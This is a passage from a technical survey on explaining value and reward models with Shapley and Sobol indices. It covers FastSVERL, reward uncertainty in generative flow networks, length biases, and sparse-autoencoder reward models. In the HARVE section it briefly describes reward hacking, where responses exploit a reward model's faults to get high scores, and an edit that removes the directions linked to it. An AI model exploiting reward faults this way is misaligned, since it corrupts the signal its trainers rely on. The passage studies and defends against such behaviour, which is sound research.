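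An index computed on a value model therefore describes a predictor under one policy. If battery charge has a high index in a delivery robot's value model, the predicted return varies with the charge while the robot follows its current policy. The index does not measure how many deliveries the robot would lose if it could not observe the charge. Drop-and-refit doesn't measure this either, because it retrains the value model without battery charge on the same recorded returns, which came from a robot that could observe it. To measure the loss, the auditor would have to hide the charge from the policy and run the robot again.

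### Approximating the explanations

Exact SVERL explanations need a calculation for every subset of features, and each calculation averages over the states. With 36 features, there are about 69 billion subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from November 2025, introduced a faster method called FastSVERL, which trains two neural networks to explain predictions or behaviour:

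1. The first network takes a state in which an impossible value masks some of the features, and learns to predict the full model's output by minimising squared error. The best such prediction is the average output given the visible features, so one network covers every subset.
2. The second network learns to output the Shapley values of all the features in a state at once.

Explaining performance needs a further network to predict the return when features are hidden from the agent.

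Beechey and Şimşek compared the approximations with exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01. For an action probability, which lies between 0 and 1, this means a typical error of less than 0.1.

They also explained the agent's choice of actions in larger versions of the game, with up to 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states. Each network took roughly a million updates to train, and this number changed little as the game grew. No exact values were available for these versions, and as Beechey and Şimşek point out, a stable training loss does not show that the explanations are accurate.

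An attribution of a value model can quickly go out of date as the policy changes. In another experiment, an agent and the networks explaining its predicted returns were trained at the same time. When the explanation networks received only one or two updates per policy update, the error rose sharply while the agent was improving fast, but it stayed relatively low with 10 or 50. An index computed during training should therefore be recomputed after large changes to the policy.

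FastSVERL's first network could also help to estimate distributional indices, although Beechey and Şimşek do not use it this way. When the network is given only the features in a set $G$, the variance of its predictions across states estimates $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[V \mid X_G])$, where $V$ is the value model's output. First-order and total Sobol indices and Shapley effects can be computed from this quantity. Training the network on sines and cosines of $V$, instead of $V$ itself, would give an approximate MMD index.

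The main obstacle is continuous states, such as the coordinates of most robots. Both networks need states in proportion to how often the policy visits them, but recorded experience covers a high-dimensional continuous space only sparsely. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of this distribution of states and leave that to future work.

### Uncertain rewards and the policies trained on them

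Sobol indices have also been useful for identifying which uncertainties in a learned reward change what a policy does. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) studied generative flow networks in *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*. These networks build an object step by step and aim to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward. Uncertainty in the reward model therefore makes the choices of a network trained on it uncertain too.

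One of their tests concerns a process reward model, which scores the steps of a piece of reasoning and not only the final answer. The policy writes arithmetic expressions with 17 tokens, made up of digits, operators and an end marker. The experiment has four stages:

1. Train many versions of the process reward model, each on 20 labelled examples from a pool of 40 arithmetic problems.
2. Train a separate policy on each version, giving 30 policies to fit a surrogate and 50 to test it.
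3. Summarise the differences between the reward models with two principal components, which are the independent directions along which their outputs vary most.
4. Fit a polynomial chaos surrogate that predicts the policy's choice at each step from the two components, and read the Sobol indices from its coefficients.

The first component roughly represents the average reward, and the second how much reward varies between problems. The first accounted for most of the variation in the policy's early choices, and the second became more important at later steps.

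The two components retain only 24.4% of the variation between the reward models, so the Sobol indices do not cover the rest. The surrogate's nominal 95% intervals contained only 68% of the test results on average. Limited data may be part of the cause, since the surrogate was fitted to only 30 policies and a degree-5 polynomial in two variables has 21 coefficients.

The surrogate did better on a chemistry task, where the policy chose a catalyst, a base, a halide and an additive for a reaction. Five components retained 30.1% of the variation in reward, and coverage was between 0.97 and 1.00 for the first three choices but 0.77 for the additive. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues take the high coverage as evidence that the discarded variation was mostly noise with no systematic effect on the policy. By the same reasoning, the low coverage in the arithmetic task suggests that the surrogate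 there misses variation that does affect the policy.

The arithmetic task also produced an effect that a variance-based index would not show. Late in an expression, the predicted probability of stopping split into two groups, nearly certain under some versions of the reward model and only moderate under others. A measure that compares whole distributions would be a natural way to follow up this result.

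These indices attribute variation in the policy to components of reward uncertainty, so they can't establish how input features affect the reward, such as whether the process reward model favours long expressions. An auditor would need to analyse the reward model's scores separately to find that out.

### Correlations and edits in language reward models

Most evidence about the features of language reward models comes from correlations. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores and lengths of 4,000 outputs and reports a strong correlation between them. The scores came from an ordinary reward model that the researchers had trained on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The correlation doesn't establish that length caused the higher scores, since longer answers may also be more complete.

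*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to a variance index. For each response, the researchers measured how much more likely it was under one language model than under a baseline of several models, then correlated this relative likelihood with the reward. The squared rank correlation was about 1% on average, but between 4% and 16% for individual models. The paper calls this a heuristic measure of the variance explained in the ranks. It is also a lower bound on the first-order Sobol index of the ranks, because a straight line cannot explain more variance than the conditional mean. If the reward rose with relative likelihood up to a point and then fell, the correlation could be zero even though the index was substantial.

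Controlled edits provide better evidence of cause. Reber and colleagues used their double-rewrite method on several leading reward models and compared the results with simple differences in reward between texts with and without an attribute. The simple differences greatly overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated that of sentiment. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove an earlier model's biases, including its preference for length. The improvement was smaller than the simple comparison suggested, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

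Reber and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, which one can convert to a variance share under strong assumptions. Suppose half of all texts have an attribute, independently of everything else, and it raises the score by $d$ standard deviations, measured among texts that agree on the attribute. Its share of the variance is

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+4},$$

or about 6% for an effect of 0.5 and 20% for an effect of 1.

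An average effect can also hide an interaction. In the earlier example of correct and wrong answers, a confident tone had an average effect of 0 but a total Sobol index of 0.5. An auditor who already has edited pairs should therefore report the average squared change as well as the average change.

The importance of an attribute can also depend on which response one edits. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) edits responses to change attributes chosen in advance, then ranks the attributes by how sensitive the reward model is to them. The researchers edited preferred responses to make them worse than the rejected ones, and rejected responses to make them better than the preferred ones. For one reward model, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the two rankings was only 0.03 to 0.18 on three datasets. For a second model, it was 0.28 to 0.49.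 A correlation of 0.03 means that the two rankings order about 52% of attribute pairs the same way, hardly better than chance. An audit that pools both kinds of response could conceal this difference, which is similar to the effect of changing the reference distribution.

Some reward models are easier to analyse because they take named features as input. *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modelling in RLHF* (2024) describes one that scores summaries of product reviews from features chosen by experts. The researchers raised and lowered each feature by 0.1 at many settings, holding the others fixed, and added up the signed differences in score. Hallucination had the most influence. A feature with an ideal middle value could appear unimportant, because the signed differences on either side of that value can cancel. Sobol indices would avoid this problem, and pick-freeze could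 estimate them directly if the features were independent.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* has the closest experiment to drop-and-refit, with reward models trained on text plus one measured feature at a time. The gain over text alone measures what a feature adds without the other measured features, so features that nearly duplicate each other could score high here and near zero under drop-and-refit.

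Researchers have also compared whole distributions of rewards, though without attributing the differences to features. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models differ greatly in the scale and range of the scores they give to single-token responses. It suggests that a positive skew in these scores may be appropriate, because training pushes a policy toward the highest rewards, so differences in the upper tail matter most. For the same reason, an auditor could use a kernel with a high threshold to find which features put a response's reward above that threshold.

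### Attribution inside the reward model

Another approach replaces measured properties of the text with features that a network learns. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each number represents one recognisable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around such a list. Its score is a weighted sum,

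$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter language model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

The researchers had GPT-4o name each feature from texts that activated it. Features for ethical considerations and for calculations and programming had positive weights, while features for offensive language and harmful advice had negative ones. The names are approximate. For example, one of the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature is a standard closing line inviting the user to ask more questions.

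A feature's importance depends on how much the feature varies as well as on its weight. Suppose one feature has a weight of 8 and is active in 1% of responses, while another has a weight of 4 and is active in half of them, both with strength 1 when active. If they are independent, the first contributes $8^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.63$ to the variance of the score and the second contributes $4^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 4$. In SARM the features are not independent, if only because a limited number can be active at once. An auditor could still compute importance indices from the recorded strengths with the methods for dependent features, and would not need a surrogate to compute the score from the features.

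To test whether a feature controls the reward, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. The distribution of rewards for good responses to safety prompts shifted clearly upward, while the distribution for all other texts barely changed. Those other texts included both bad responses to safety prompts and responses to every other kind of prompt, so their combined distribution could hide a shift among the bad responses. Plotting the bad responses separately would better test whether the edit rewards safe behaviour or merely talk about safety.

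The added structure did not reduce accuracy in the larger model. That model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model nearly twice the size. Starting the autoencoder from random weights instead of pretrained ones lowered the score to 68.4. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2.

Features inside a model can overlap, just as measured features can. *HARVE* (2026) describes editing reward models to remove internal directions associated with reward hacking, meaning high scores for responses that exploit the model's faults. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with a direction for style, which was only weakly correlated with length (0.20). Removing the whole hacking direction raised the rate at which the model preferred the correct response by an average of 16.67 percentage points on the targeted tests. Removing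 only its style part, or only the remainder, brought limited gains.

The paper concludes that reward hacking comes from directions that interact. That may be right, but the preference rate could show the same pattern even if the directions don't interact in the score. If a bad response leads by 1 point and each of two edits lowers its score by 0.6, neither edit changes the preference alone, but both together do. Computing total indices on the scores instead of the preference rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

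Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested the more basic assumption that the components contributing most to a reward model's score also have the largest causal effect on it. The reward is a linear function of the model's final internal state, which is a sum of contributions from every layer, so the reward splits exactly among 64 components, two in each of 32 layers. Nadaf compared this split with patching, which replaces one component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one, reruns the rest of the model, and records the change in reward.

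The rank correlations between the two measures were:

| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the linear split for Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three layers contributed the most, with 5.60 points from the final one. Patching had its largest effects in the first two layers, up to 30.31 points. According to Nadaf, this is because other parts of the network can compensate for a change in a late layer but not for damage to an early one. Some disagreement is also to be expected because the linear split includes only what a component adds directly to the final state, whereas patching includes everything it changes in later layers.

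The evidence is limited. Nadaf ran other analyses on about 695 preference pairs per model, but each correlation in the table comes from a single pair, or three pairs per model, and he cautions that they are point estimates. They show that the linear split can fail as a guide to causal importance, but not how often it does. They concern network components, so they do not directly test an index for length or any other input feature.

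His tests of particular biases are even less certain, because each uses one to three pairs. Skywork appeared to penalise length in three pairs, but adding an internal direction for verbosity raised its reward. Adding a direction for either confidence or hedging also raised the reward, although the two qualities are nearly opposites. The directions may share some other property that raises the reward, such as fluency, which would make their names misleading.
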